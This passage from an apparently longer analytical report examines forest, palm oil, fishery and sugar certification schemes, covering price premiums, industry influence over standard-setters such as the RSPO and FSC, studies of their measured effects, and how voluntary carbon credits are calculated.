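The area certified by the FSC has also shrunk from an earlier peak. According to FSC figures from April 2019, Europe had 99.8 million certified hectares, or 50.4 percent of the total, which implies about 198 million hectares worldwide. Europe's certified area has since fallen by a third. The FSC halted trade in certified wood from Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and still works to keep Russian timber out of its supply chains.

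### What buyers pay

Different kinds of evidence on premiums measure different things. Surveys ask consumers what they would pay. Kollert and Lagan (2005), in *Do Certified Tropical Logs Fetch a Market Premium?*, note that many claims of a 2 to 30 percent premium rest on such surveys, which leave out what the producer receives. Traders' asking prices are closer to the market. TTJ's *Price premiums examined* described a report by the British timber trade and government that found premiums of up to 30 percent on some certified Brazilian hardwoods but none on softwood, where certified supply was plentiful. Elsewhere TTJ put asking premiums for FSC-certified sawn hardwood from Africa and Brazil at 20 to 50 percent. These are importers' prices, and the forest manager may receive only part of the premium.

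Records of actual sales are the best evidence of whether buyers pay more for certified goods. *Are There Price Premiums for Certified Wood?* (Yamamoto, Takeuchi and Shinkuma, 2023) analysed more than 38,000 log auction transactions in Shizuoka, Japan. Certified logs sold for more, especially those of small diameter, which the researchers attribute to demand from pulp and paper manufacturers. This suggests that the premium comes more from companies than from shoppers.

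WWF's *Profitability and Sustainability in Responsible Forestry* also subtracted costs. On average, the companies it examined earned an extra US$1.80 per cubic metre of FSC-certified wood after paying for certification. Small, medium and tropical producers did best, which seems to contradict the invented example above. But the study covered only eleven companies, according to FSC US's *WWF Study Finds Economic Benefits of FSC in the Tropics* (2015), and they were already certified. Small tropical firms that expected to lose money on certification would not have been in the sample. The average therefore shows that certification can be profitable in the tropics, but not that it would be for a typical uncertified producer there.

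### The limits of buyer pressure

Few shoppers ask for the FSC label. Five years after Home Depot's pledge, Trillium Asset Management blamed slow progress on a shortage of FSC-certified wood and very limited consumer demand. A survey cited by the Global Nonviolent Action Database found that 75 percent of Americans preferred environmentally friendly products, but only if the price was the same.

The head of the Forestry Commission told an anniversary meeting, covered by TTJ, that more than 70 percent of Britain's home-grown timber came from certified forests in 2001. He said less than 10 percent reached the final user with the label, and he asked the buyers there to choose certified wood. Without demand from buyers, a sawmill has little reason to pay for the chain-of-custody audit that would keep the label on the wood.

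Producers can also sell uncertified wood elsewhere. Murphy and Bendell warned that pressure from European and North American consumers might only redirect trade, with certified timber going to those markets and the rest to Japan and South-East Asia. Suppose a country exports 100 shiploads of timber, 30 of them from forests that already meet the standard. If European buyers want 25 certified shiploads, exporters can supply them from those 30 and send the rest to less demanding customers without any forest manager changing anything.

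A boycott has the same weakness. Home Depot cut its purchases from Indonesia by more than 85 percent over illegal and destructive logging, and kept a supplier that was working toward FSC certification. This protected the company from the charge of selling such wood, but other suppliers could look for customers who were less strict about how their wood was logged.

The producers who join first often have the least to change. Levin and colleagues summarise a theory by Bernstein and Cashore in which a certification scheme starts with firms that campaigners have shamed and firms that already meet much of the standard. The remaining firms face higher costs and stay out unless the scheme relaxes its rules or demand for certified goods rises. A large certified area is therefore weak evidence that forestry has improved, and measuring the change requires comparing certified forests with similar uncertified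 ones.

### Carbon credits and the missing product

A company that offsets its emissions with a carbon credit is buying the right to make a statement about itself, such as that it has compensated for its flights. It receives no physical product, whereas someone who buys a plank can use it even if its label is false.

The buyer can also check less. Levin and colleagues mention a hydropower project in Hubei, China, under the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's crediting system. The station was to supply 57,440 megawatt-hours a year in place of electricity from thermal power plants on the same grid. An auditor can visit the dam and read its meter, but the credits also depend on a baseline, the emissions assumed to occur without the project, which nobody can observe. If the station would have gone ahead without income from credits, the credits represent no reduction. Levin and colleagues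 argue that because the rules on this point were unclear, investors could not be sure that their credits stood for real cuts.

Nobody can tell from a plank how loggers treated a stream, but a campaigner can trace the plank to a forest and photograph the damage, as groups did before confronting retailers. Someone who doubts a carbon credit has to dispute an estimate of what would have happened without the project, which is harder to use in a public campaign.

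A strong carbon credit and a weak one support the same advertising claim, so a buyer who cares only about the claim will choose the cheaper one. Some buyers did worry about their reputations, and the Gold Standard began as an extra certificate for Clean Development Mechanism projects that met stricter environmental and social conditions. Its customers had to pay more for a difference they could not observe themselves.

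## Industry control and rival standards in palm oil, fish, sugar and timber

Buyers who cannot check a claim themselves have to trust the body that wrote the rules. The companies bound by the rules often fund that body and sometimes vote in it. Capture occurs when a rule-maker's decisions shift toward the interests of those it is meant to constrain. Economists first used the word for public regulators that came to serve the industries they supervised.

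Industry influence can be capture, but it can also be expertise or honest compromise. A palm grower knows how long it takes to retrain a mill's workforce, and a rule written without that knowledge may fail in practice. Such advice counts as expertise if outsiders can check it and it sometimes supports a stricter rule. A compromise is honest if it is made openly, each side gives something up, and either could have refused. The FSC's 1997 rule on uncertified fibre is hard to classify because it addressed a real shortage but also gave industry much of what it wanted.

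Four tests help to tell these cases apart. A standard-setter's voting rules and sources of income show whether companies could capture it. Its conduct shows whether they have, particularly whether it tightens rules against its members' interests and whether it expels violators.

### Who votes and who pays in palm oil

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), formed in 2004, certifies plantations of oil palm, a crop that has replaced large areas of rainforest in Indonesia and Malaysia. Its constitution, *The Statutes of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil* (2024), divides voting members into seven sectors and sets the weight of each. The table combines those weights with the turnout in the RSPO's *Summary Report and Voting Results of the 22nd General Assembly* (2025).

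| Sector | Voting weight (%) | Votes cast, including proxies | Weight per vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil palm growers | 25.0 | 75 | 0.33 |
| Processors and traders | 12.5 | 47 | 0.27 |
| Consumer goods manufacturers | 12.5 | 14 | 0.89 |
| Retailers | 12.5 | 7 | 1.79 |
| Banks and investors | 12.5 | 2 | 6.25 |
| Environmental NGOs | 12.5 | 14 | 0.89 |
| Social NGOs | 12.5 | 12 | 1.04 |

Companies hold 75 percent of the voting weight in the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, compared with a third in the FSC, and a simple majority passes most resolutions. NGOs can outvote growers and processors only with the support of most manufacturers, retailers and banks. A members' resolution needs backers from at least three sectors, but all three can be commercial.

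The board offers NGOs more protection. It has 16 seats, four for growers and two for each of the other sectors, and it normally decides by consensus, so a determined NGO member can block a proposal. But after the 2025 assembly, both seats for banks and one of the two for retailers were empty, which left growers and processors with six of the 13 occupied seats. According to the RSPO's *Updates & Announcement* (2026), no member put forward a candidate for the vacant seats in November 2026 either. Retailers gave certification much of its force by demanding it from suppliers, but few of them now take part in running the RSPO.

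The RSPO's income depends mainly on the volume of certified oil that companies trade. Its *Audited Financial Statements* (2025) reported income of 91.8 million Malaysian ringgit (RM) for the year to June 2025. Contributions and fees on trade in certified oil supplied RM64.1 million, or 70 percent, and membership subscriptions RM23.3 million. In the year to June 2019, these contributions and fees came to RM30.3 million, or 64 percent of income, according to the RSPO's accounts (2020).

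On these figures, the RSPO has a financial reason to avoid losing growers. If a strict new rule drove out growers with a fifth of the certified volume, and trade income fell by the same proportion, the RSPO would lose about RM12.8 million a year, more than its pre-tax surplus of RM11.4 million. Expelling one medium-sized company would cost it far less, so the RSPO faces more financial pressure when it sets general rules than when it sanctions individual companies.

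### Whether the palm oil rules tightened

The RSPO's 2018 standard required growers to follow the High Carbon Stock Approach, a method for deciding which land counts as forest and must not be cleared. The 2024 revision kept the cut-off dates for clearing forest and peat. But in *RAN Responds to the RSPO's Revised Certification Standard*, Rainforest Action Network, an American campaign group, criticised the revision for dropping the duty to follow the full method and for replacing the definition of high-carbon forest with the RSPO's own. The group also objected to plans for a separate standard for heavily forested countries, which it feared might permit some clearing.

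Other parts of the standard became stricter. Dialogue Earth reports that growers and mills must now disclose their water use and that the list of restricted pesticides is longer. According to Eco-Business' *RSPO on new standards*, growers can also no longer indefinitely put off repaying migrant workers' recruitment fees. The RSPO (2024) called some of the criticism factually incorrect and noted that its board, which includes NGOs, had endorsed the text unanimously. The revision raised growers' labour costs but gave them more leeway on forests, so industry capture alone does not explain it.

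A year later, RSPO members voted to delay the date on which the new standard would become compulsory. Colombia's federation of palm growers and four other growers' groups and companies proposed moving it from November 2025 to 31 May 2026, with a possible further extension of six months. The 2018 standard would stay in force in the meantime. The *Resolution to Postpone the Mandatory Entry into Force* (2025) explains that the RSPO had not finished its rules for auditors, its updated living-wage procedure or the training material for lead auditors.

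The resolution to delay passed with 58.94 percent in favour and 36.57 percent against. NGOs hold 25 percent of the voting weight, so at least 11.57 percentage points of the opposition came from companies. The resolution would have failed under a two-thirds rule like the FSC's. The missing documents were a fair reason to wait, but the RSPO's secretariat was responsible for producing them, and growers who wanted more time benefited from its lateness.

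### Suspensions in palm oil

Under the 2024 statutes, unpaid complaints panels that are separate from the board can suspend or expel a member without its approval. This is an improvement on 2016, when the board still had to endorse the panel's decisions.

In 2016 the RSPO suspended the certificates of IOI, a Malaysian producer and founding member, over its operations in Indonesian Borneo. NGOs had first complained about them six years earlier, according to Eco-Business' *Malaysian palm oil giant IOI suspended from RSPO*. Unilever cancelled its contract with IOI, which then sued the RSPO. CosmeticsDesign-Asia's *Palm oil giant drops lawsuit against RSPO* (2016) reported that IOI withdrew the suit in June after agreeing on an action plan. The suspension lasted from 1 April to 8 August. Environmental groups thought it was lifted too early because IOI had not yet shown progress on the ground,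 according to Mongabay's *RSPO lifts suspension of Malaysian palm oil giant IOI* (2016). The RSPO had nevertheless penalised a large founding member at some legal risk to itself.

In 2021 NGOs alleged that First Resources, an Indonesian palm oil producer, secretly controlled companies that were clearing forest. According to Mongabay's *RSPO sparks NGO outrage for dismissing complaint over alleged shadow companies* (2025), the RSPO panel accepted that First Resources and one of these companies had the same beneficial owner, the person who ultimately profits from a business. Because that company was not an RSPO member, the panel held that the rules did not require it to treat the two as one group. It dismissed the deforestation complaint but suspended First Resources for three months for misleading the panel. First Resources had called the other company an "ad-hoc supplier", although their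 transactions came to $100 million, about a tenth of its sales. First Resources denied concealing anything.

An appeals panel upheld the result in December 2025. Forest Peoples Programme's *Why the RSPO's Latest Appeals Decision* argues that the panel set aside a clause under which entities with the same beneficial owner "shall be deemed to be part of a Group". The organisation had held a seat on the RSPO's board until the previous month. The RSPO told Mongabay that its rules did not fully cover such cases and that it was revising them. The published account contains no evidence that First Resources influenced the panel. The problem was the membership rules and the panel's narrow reading of them, both of which favoured companies with complicated ownership.

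Several large buyers had stopped buying from First Resources after a press investigation in 2023, two years before the panel ruled. Cases can also stay open for years after a ruling. In November 2018 the panel ordered an auditor to suspend the certificate of a mill owned by Felda Global Ventures, a Malaysian producer, according to *Felda Global Ventures (FGV)*, a timeline by the palm oil company Musim Mas. Almost six years later the panel was still waiting for a document from Felda, according to the *Minutes of the Complaints Panel meeting No. 9/2024* (2024). The RSPO moves faster against members who don't file their reports. A member that fails to file its annual progress report three years running loses its membership, according to the *Final list of ACOP 2025 non-submitters* (2026).

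### Fish and sugar

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) has no voting members, so industry cannot control it through votes. WWF and Unilever, then one of the world's largest buyers of frozen fish, founded it in 1997, and it became independent of both in 1999. A board of trustees runs it and takes advice from technical experts and stakeholders. Its ties to industry are clearer in its funding. Companies pay fees to print the MSC's blue label on their products, and these fees supply most of its income, so its budget grows with sales of labelled fish.

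An independent auditor decides whether a fishery passes, and critics can then take the decision to an independent adjudicator. The adjudicator asks whether the auditor made a serious error or gave a score that no reasonable auditor could have given, which is a narrower question than whether the fishery is sustainable. Christian, Ainley and colleagues (2013), in *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications*, counted 19 formal objections, only one of which had kept a fishery from certification. Several of the researchers worked for groups that had objected, and the auditors may have been right in most cases. But because the test is so narrow, even a well-founded objection could fail.

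In 2020 WWF itself objected to the MSC certification of a Japanese longline fishery for Atlantic bluefin tuna, but its objection failed. The year before, however, the mackerel fisheries of the north-east Atlantic had lost their MSC certificates after the stock fell too low. Applying its rules cost the MSC licence income from a popular fish, which counts against the claim that it certifies any fish that sells well.

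Most members of Bonsucro, a London-based body that certifies sugar cane, are companies that grow, mill, trade or buy sugar. Cambodian villagers accused companies linked to one member, the Thai sugar company Mitr Phol, of forcing them off their land in 2008 and 2009. Mitr Phol left Bonsucro while a complaint about the alleged evictions was open, and Bonsucro readmitted it in 2015. Bonsucro's handling of the company led to a complaint to the British government.

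In 2019 three NGOs complained about Bonsucro itself to the UK National Contact Point, a government office that hears complaints under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. In 2022 the office found that Bonsucro had not checked Mitr Phol's record carefully enough before readmitting it, and had not used its influence over the company enough. The office cannot fine anyone or award compensation. The villagers had to go outside Bonsucro to get a ruling on how it had treated their complaint. The case also shows that a member can leave to escape a pending complaint and later rejoin.

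### The industry's own forest labels

Forest companies also influenced certification by setting up their own schemes. The American forest and paper industry launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. In Europe, associations of forest owners founded the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999, partly because many small family owners thought FSC rules better suited to large estates. PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its benchmark, whereas the FSC applies one worldwide set of principles. PEFC endorsed the SFI in 2005. A landowner who finds the FSC too strict can therefore choose another label that many buyers accept.

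Auld cites conflicting research on whether this rivalry raised standards. One of these studies, Overdevest (2010), found that comparisons between competing forest schemes led the producer-backed ones to raise their standards. The SFI's history fits this finding. It added outside audits, then became independent of the trade association in 2007, with a board divided equally among economic, environmental and social interests, much like the FSC's chambers.

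On the other side, Auld lists three studies that found downward pressure from competition, and several others in which schemes that business started or controlled had looser requirements. He also notes that when rivals cooperate, the stricter scheme may have to water down its rules to reach agreement. In Earthsight's *The urgent need for immediate structural reform at FSC* (2021), an open letter to the FSC's board, 33 NGOs accused the FSC of using its rivals' weaknesses as an excuse. They said that PEFC had similar or worse problems, but that the FSC's aim was "not to be the least bad wood label".

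These findings are compatible, because rivalry can raise the standards of weaker schemes while holding back the stricter one. The upward effect is easier to document. NGOs could publish comparisons that embarrassed the SFI and PEFC, and the changes that followed are visible in those schemes' rules. It is harder to prove that competition lowered the FSC's standards. The 1997 fibre rule came two years before PEFC existed, and the FSC would have faced pressure to increase supply even without a competitor, since retailers could not stock a label that too few forests carried. A rival mostly adds to that pressure by giving dissatisfied companies an alternative.

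### Greenpeace leaves the FSC

Greenpeace International, a founding member of the FSC, announced in March 2018 that it would not renew its membership. Greenpeace International (2018) said that certification could still protect forests and people's rights, but that it no longer had confidence that the FSC alone could "consistently guarantee enough protection". It said the FSC applied its rules unevenly, especially in countries with weak governance, and asked for audit reports and maps of certified forests to be made public. *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* (2018) reported that it had also accused the FSC of becoming a "tool for forestry and timber extraction".

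Two votes lay behind the dispute. In 2014 FSC members passed Motion 65, which Greenpeace helped write and which aimed to end logging in intact forest landscapes, the largest remaining blocks of undisturbed forest. Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace said in Eco-Business' *Greenpeace International ends its Forest Stewardship Council membership*, a story republished from the news site Mongabay, that certified companies were still logging these forests almost four years later. In 2017 the general assembly rejected a motion to publish the maps. Kim Carstensen, the FSC's director general, thought the resistance came mainly from certificate holders who worried about how campaigners would use the maps, but he agreed that the FSC needed to find a way to publish them.

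Carstensen called the departure sad and said that the FSC could not protect intact forests without government help. In its formal reply, the FSC (2018) argued that forest protection could not work without responsible management, and that the departure would not upset the balance among its chambers because other international environmental groups remained. It also noted that Greenpeace still regarded the FSC as the only acceptable forest label. Greenpeace did advise companies to prefer recycled fibre and, when they needed new wood, to buy "100% FSC" with extra checks of their own.

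FSC US's *Statement about Greenpeace International* (2018) presented Greenpeace International's decision to leave FSC mainly as decentralisation, since national offices could choose for themselves whether to stay. Offices in the United States, Canada and several other countries did stay. But Greenpeace International's own statement cited lost confidence, so decentralisation better explains why some offices stayed than why the parent organisation left.

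Greenpeace also criticised the FSC for waiting until outsiders exposed abuses, citing Korindo, a South Korean group that campaigners accused of clearing about 300 square kilometres of Indonesian rainforest for oil palm. The FSC investigated for two years, and according to Eco-Business' *FSC report on palm giant Korindo lists litany of violations*, Korindo then sent the FSC a letter ordering it not to publish further details. The FSC cut its ties with the company in 2021. As with IOI, an NGO did the early investigating and the company responded through lawyers, which makes sanctions expensive for a standard-setter without public legal authority.

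### Balanced votes and income from volume

The FSC's equal chambers stop timber companies from taking it over, but its two-thirds rule lets a united economic chamber with a single ally block a stricter standard. The defeat of the maps motion shows how hard reform can be in a system built to keep any one group from dominating. The 33 NGOs also complained that the FSC's auditing firms can vote on the standards they are paid to apply.

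A motion that passes can still be weakened when it is carried out. Critics say that later amendments to Motion 65 opened loopholes for logging companies, according to a Mongabay story republished by Eco-Business. Industry has an advantage at this stage because a forestry company can pay staff to attend technical meetings for years, while an NGO has to divide a few people among many campaigns.

The RSPO has tried to make its daily management more independent of its members. In 2025 its assembly approved an executive committee to oversee operations, with 87.91 percent in favour. The planned committee will have an independent chair and a majority of independent members, while the elected board keeps control of policy (RSPO, 2025). Independent members may resist a particular company's lobbying, but they will still have to approve a budget that depends on sales of certified oil.

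Income that did not grow with volume would remove that pressure, but it would be hard to find. Most voting members of the RSPO pay €2,000 a year, whatever their size. Subscriptions covered only 29 percent of the RSPO's spending in the year to June 2025. To rely on subscriptions alone, it would have to more than triple them or give up most of its work. Higher subscriptions would be hardest to afford for the NGOs that are supposed to balance the companies.

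## What certification has changed in forests, plantations and fisheries

A standard-setter with balanced voting and a steady income may still change little in a forest or at sea. Its auditors check conformity, or whether a producer meets the standard. The effect of certification is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. A forest owner who never logged beside streams conforms to a ban on such logging from the first day, although the ban has changed nothing.

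Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, which examines company pledges not to produce or buy palm oil from newly cleared land. These pledges are separate from RSPO certificates but raise the same problem. The study compared 328 plantation areas linked to mills whose owners had made a pledge with 164 linked to mills whose owners had not.

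| Mill owner | Yearly deforestation, 2001–2012 (%) | Yearly deforestation, 2018–2020 (%) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 7.10 | 0.48 | −6.63 |
| No pledge | 7.12 | 0.62 | −6.50 |

Deforestation fell by more than 90 percent among companies with a pledge, but it fell almost as much elsewhere, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers attribute the overall fall to a shortage of forest left to clear, lower palm oil prices and government limits on new plantations. They acknowledge that growers without a pledge may also have held back for fear of losing buyers, in which case the pledges achieved more than the comparison suggests.

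This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same years. It removes influences that affect both groups, such as the price of palm oil, but its results are misleading if the groups were already on different trends. Researchers therefore often combine it with matching, which compares each certified forest only with uncertified ones that were similar beforehand in traits such as size, slope and distance from a city. Matching can account only for recorded traits, and datasets rarely include a manager's skill or attitude to the environment.

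### Forest cover in Mexico and Indonesia

The organisations that brought the FSC to Mexico concentrated on forests that were already well run. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, tried to separate the effect of the certificate from the effect of already being well run. They used satellite images to follow 3,010 forests from 2001 to 2012. Of these, 64 held an FSC certificate at some point. In one analysis they matched each certified forest with the four most similar uncertified ones in its region. In another they used only the 64 and compared years with a certificate to years without one.

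No version of the analysis showed a statistically significant effect on deforestation. In the main results, estimated clearing was 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points a year higher under certification. But these forests lost only about 0.11 percent of their area a year, which left little for certification to prevent, and the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers could not measure degradation, the thinning of a forest that remains standing, although many of the FSC's rules concern how companies log.

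Loggers and farmers were destroying forest rapidly in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, but *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) estimates that FSC certification reduced deforestation there by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. The study matched 67 villages that overlapped four logging concessions certified between 2005 and 2007 with 33 similar villages in uncertified concessions. Village census data also pointed to less air pollution, fewer respiratory infections and less reliance on firewood. However, gaps inside the forest grew by about 4 square kilometres per village, probably because of selective logging.

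The forest result is fragile. Its standard error was 2.9 points, so it passes only a lenient test of statistical significance, and the follow-up lasted about two years. The published formula also takes the forest a village lost from 2000 to 2006 and subtracts the loss from 2006 to 2008, without adjusting for the different lengths of the two periods. If a certified village lost 2 percentage points of forest every year and its uncertified match lost 1, the formula would give 12 − 4 = 8 for the first and 6 − 2 = 4 for the second, a benefit of 4 points although neither village's rate of loss changed. The researchers did not match villages on past deforestation, so they cannot rule out such a difference in rates.

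### Large mammals in Central Africa

Selective logging leaves most trees standing, but the logging roads let hunters in. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting damage with camera traps in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The study paired seven FSC concessions with seven nearby uncertified ones, chose sites within each pair at similar distances from roads, rivers and settlements, and collected nearly 1.3 million photographs from 474 locations.

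The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The ratio was 2.7 for animals over 100 kg and 2.5 for forest elephants, but there was no difference for species under 10 kg. This pattern suggests a difference in hunting, because hunters prefer large animals, whose numbers recover slowly. FSC-certified companies close old logging roads, forbid the transport of bushmeat and employ rangers.

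Satellite images would not have shown this difference. It appeared in all seven pairs for animals above 10 kg, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause is still uncertain because the study has no measurements from before certification, and the companies that sought certificates may already have been the ones that controlled hunting. One certified company also refused access. *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias, Cagnacci and Rosalino, 2024) reviewed 57 studies and found a greater variety of plants in certified areas, while the response of mammals depended on the traits of each species.

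### Oil palm plantations with little forest left

*Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2017) examined 2,331 plantations, 163 of which had RSPO certificates or had formally begun the process. The researchers matched those 163 with similar uncertified plantations, using data up to 2008, and tracked forest loss by satellite from 2001 to 2015. Certification cut deforestation by a third, from an expected 9.8 percent a year to 6.6 percent. It had no detectable effect on the clearing of peatland forest, and the researchers concluded that it had not reduced fires.

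Certification saved about 21 square kilometres of forest. Plantations in Kalimantan and Sumatra lost nearly 24,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015. Companies had mostly certified old plantations with hardly any forest, and by 2015 certified plantations contained less than 1 percent of the forest left on Indonesian oil palm plantations.

Certified plantations had lost 84 percent of the forest they had in 2000, compared with 38 percent for uncertified ones. About 97 percent of the loss on certified plantations came before the company declared its intention to certify. This is partly because a plantation needs a working mill before it can join, and a mill needs enough planted land to supply it. Carlson and colleagues also suggest that some companies may have hurried to clear land before the rules applied to them.

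When plantations were matched only on data up to 2003, before the RSPO existed, deforestation four to eight years before certification was 36 percent higher than expected, and the later reduction was no longer statistically significant. Whether certification saved forest overall therefore depends on whether the prospect of joining caused the earlier clearing.

Some clearing may also have moved elsewhere. Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict examined this possibility in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*. According to Stigler and colleagues' summary of the result, clearing outside Indonesia's official forest zone offset the reductions.

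### Fish stocks that governments already managed

MSC-certified fisheries conform well to their standard. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues, 2012) compared 45 fish stocks that had certified fisheries with 179 that did not. It found that 74 percent of the certified stocks were larger than the size that gives the greatest sustainable catch, against 44 percent of the others. *Wild-caught fish populations targeted by MSC-certified fisheries have higher relative abundance* (2022) classed 9 percent of MSC stocks as overfished, compared with 26 to 33 percent of other stocks. MSC employees worked on both studies, but most of the data came from an independent collection of scientific stock assessments.

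Selection could produce this gap even if no fishery changed its practices. Fisheries first go through a confidential preliminary assessment, and assessors had advised 55 percent of 447 applicants against going further. Only 16 percent of 25 stocks in that group were above the target size. *Inclusivity Enrollment and Success in Marine Stewardship Council MSC Seafood Sustainability Certification* (2025), a University of Washington student paper, found that good existing governance and plentiful fish were among the best predictors of enrolment. The 2022 researchers described their results as associations, not causes. The Marine Stewardship Council announced them under the headline *Fish stocks more abundant when targeted by fisheries certified as sustainable* (2022), which readers could easily take as a causal claim.

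In *Comparing voluntary and government-mandated management measures for meeting sustainable fishing targets*, Melnychuk, Lees and colleagues (2025) studied 301 fish stocks over time, which let them separate the effects of certification from those of government measures such as catch limits. Evidensia's plain-language summary of the study, *Voluntary market-driven approaches in fisheries management*, describes the government measures as having a much stronger influence than certification. Rebuilding plans, which are emergency limits on fishing for depleted stocks, had an especially large effect.

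Certification still had some association with recovery. Stocks grew after auditors attached conditions to a certificate or suspended it, so the threat of losing the label may matter more than holding it. The lead researcher works for the MSC, and the analysis does not correct for the fact that fisheries choose whether to seek certification. Certification was also rare where government management was weak, so it is hard to know what a label could do there.

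### Reviews, and the part governments play

*Effectiveness and economic viability of forest certification*, a systematic review, found positive effects on deforestation in 54 percent of cases and none in the other 46 percent. It found positive effects on degradation in 70 percent of cases. The difference is plausible because certification governs how companies log, while much permanent clearing is for farming. But counting results gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, and Blackman and colleagues point out that studies that ignore self-selection usually report larger benefits.

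A stricter review, *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (2025), covered 45 impact evaluations of certification and land tenure policies combined. It was produced by the evaluation unit of the Green Climate Fund, an international fund for climate projects in developing countries. The review had enough sound evidence to pool the results on land tenure but very little on certification, and it called for more rigorous certification studies.

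Differences in government enforcement help explain the mixed results. Mexico's environment ministry promoted FSC certification partly because it lacked the staff to police its logging permits, but there is no sign that clearing fell. Indonesian regulations required palm oil companies to use all the arable land they leased, including forest, so a grower that left trees standing could be breaking the law. In Central Africa, a logging company can close its roads and send out its own rangers. Certification can probably make up for a weak state where the company controls the cause of the damage, but much less where land law or outsiders cause it.

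Results may also change over time. Carlson and colleagues expect the benefits of certification to grow if certified plantations keep their remaining forest while others continue to clear theirs. Stigler and colleagues think company pledges may matter more when high palm oil prices or weaker public rules make clearing attractive again. Neither idea has been properly tested yet.

### What forest-cover data leave out

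Certifiers can reply that tree cover is only part of what they check. The FSC's ten principles include workers' rights, indigenous peoples' rights and relations with local communities. RSPO growers must obtain the free, prior and informed consent of communities before developing their land. Satellite images cannot show whether a company paid its workers properly or asked permission to plant.

Audit records partly support this reply. *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?* (Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage, 2014) analysed 1,162 corrections that auditors demanded from 35 FSC forests in Mexico. Most addressed minor procedural matters, and they dealt more with social, economic and legal issues than with environmental changes on the ground. Newsom and Hewitt's earlier study of 129 certified forests in 21 countries found that most corrections required substantial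 changes on the ground. Such demands are better evidence of an effect than the certificate itself, but they come from the auditors, not from independent measurement. The Kalimantan study's village data on illness and firewood are a rare attempt to measure social results independently.

The case that certification improves traceability is stronger. Stigler and colleagues found that the average palm oil refining company bought from 138 mills a year, and that a link between a refiner and a mill had only a 47 percent chance of lasting until the next year. Few buyers could trace such a chain alone. Chain-of-custody records can make it traceable where suppliers keep certified oil separate from other oil. The RSPO also publishes audit reports with plantation boundaries, which Carlson and colleagues used to build their dataset. But growers did not have to publish the boundaries of the areas they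 had set aside for conservation, so outsiders could not use satellite images to check whether those areas were intact.

### What a buyer or government can fairly conclude

A buyer can treat a certificate as evidence about where a product came from. MSC fish is less likely than other fish to come from an overfished stock, whether or not certification is the reason. RSPO oil comes from plantations with less recent forest loss than others, but that does not make it deforestation-free. Carlson said in Mongabay's *Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017) that the standard was not sufficient for companies with zero-deforestation commitments, because certified plantations still lost forest. The RSPO tightened its forest rules in 2018, after the period her study covered.

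A buyer of certified products cannot conclude that its purchase saved a forest or a fish stock. Sellers of carbon credits do make this kind of claim, and they need more exact evidence for it because each credit stands for a specific quantity of emissions.

A government deciding which timber to buy or which palm oil to admit can use a certificate as evidence of how companies produced it, on the points the standard covers. The number of certified hectares is a poor measure of progress against deforestation. In fisheries, public catch limits and rebuilding plans account for most of the measured recovery. Most certified fisheries depend on them, so a ministry that relaxed its catch limits because its fleet held MSC certificates would put both the fish and the certificates at risk.

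## How a voluntary carbon credit is made

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2), or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company that buys the credit can use it to offset a tonne of its own emissions. The market is called voluntary because most buyers have no legal duty to offset their emissions, although airlines now use some of the same credits to comply with an international scheme. Verra, the largest crediting programme, has issued about 1.3 billion credits to 2,579 projects in 132 countries, according to *Verra Wins ICVCM Approval for VCS Version 5* (2026).

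The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) assesses crediting programmes. Under the definition in ICVCM's *Core Carbon Principles* (2024), the size of a reduction is the difference between emissions in a baseline scenario and emissions under the project, adjusted for leakage, which is any rise in emissions that the project causes elsewhere. Forest projects also set some credits aside in case the trees later burn or someone cuts them down, an event known as a reversal. The full formula is:

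credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage − buffer for reversal

### The arithmetic of a forest project

In this invented example, a developer, the company or organisation that runs a project, protects 100,000 hectares of forest that store 400 tonnes of CO2 per hectare. It pays for patrols and helps nearby farmers grow more on land they have already cleared. The project's baseline assumes that 2 percent of the original forest area would be lost each year without the project. Satellite images show a loss of 0.4 percent. For simplicity, leakage is zero and the buffer is 20 percent.

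| Item | Calculation | Tonnes of CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline emissions | 2,000 ha × 400 t | 800,000 |
| Project emissions | 400 ha × 400 t | 160,000 |
| Claimed reduction | 800,000 − 160,000 | 640,000 |
| Buffer | 20% of 640,000 | 128,000 |
| Credits issued | 640,000 − 128,000 | 512,000 |

If comparable forest without a project loses 0.5 percent a year, the correct baseline is 200,000 tonnes and the project avoided only 40,000. That is about 8 percent of the 512,000 credits on sale, and the rest are overcrediting. The project did cut the rate of clearing by a fifth, but its baseline was four times the correct figure. Because credits are calculated by subtracting actual losses from the baseline, this error produced almost 13 credits for each tonne avoided. Each 0.1 percentage point added to the assumed loss gives the developer another 32,000 credits a year, even if the project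 saves no more trees.

### Additionality, leakage and permanence

The online Offset Guide defines a project as additional if it would not have happened without income from carbon credits. Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* (2025) uses "free-rider" for an activity that earns credits but needed no help from the carbon market.

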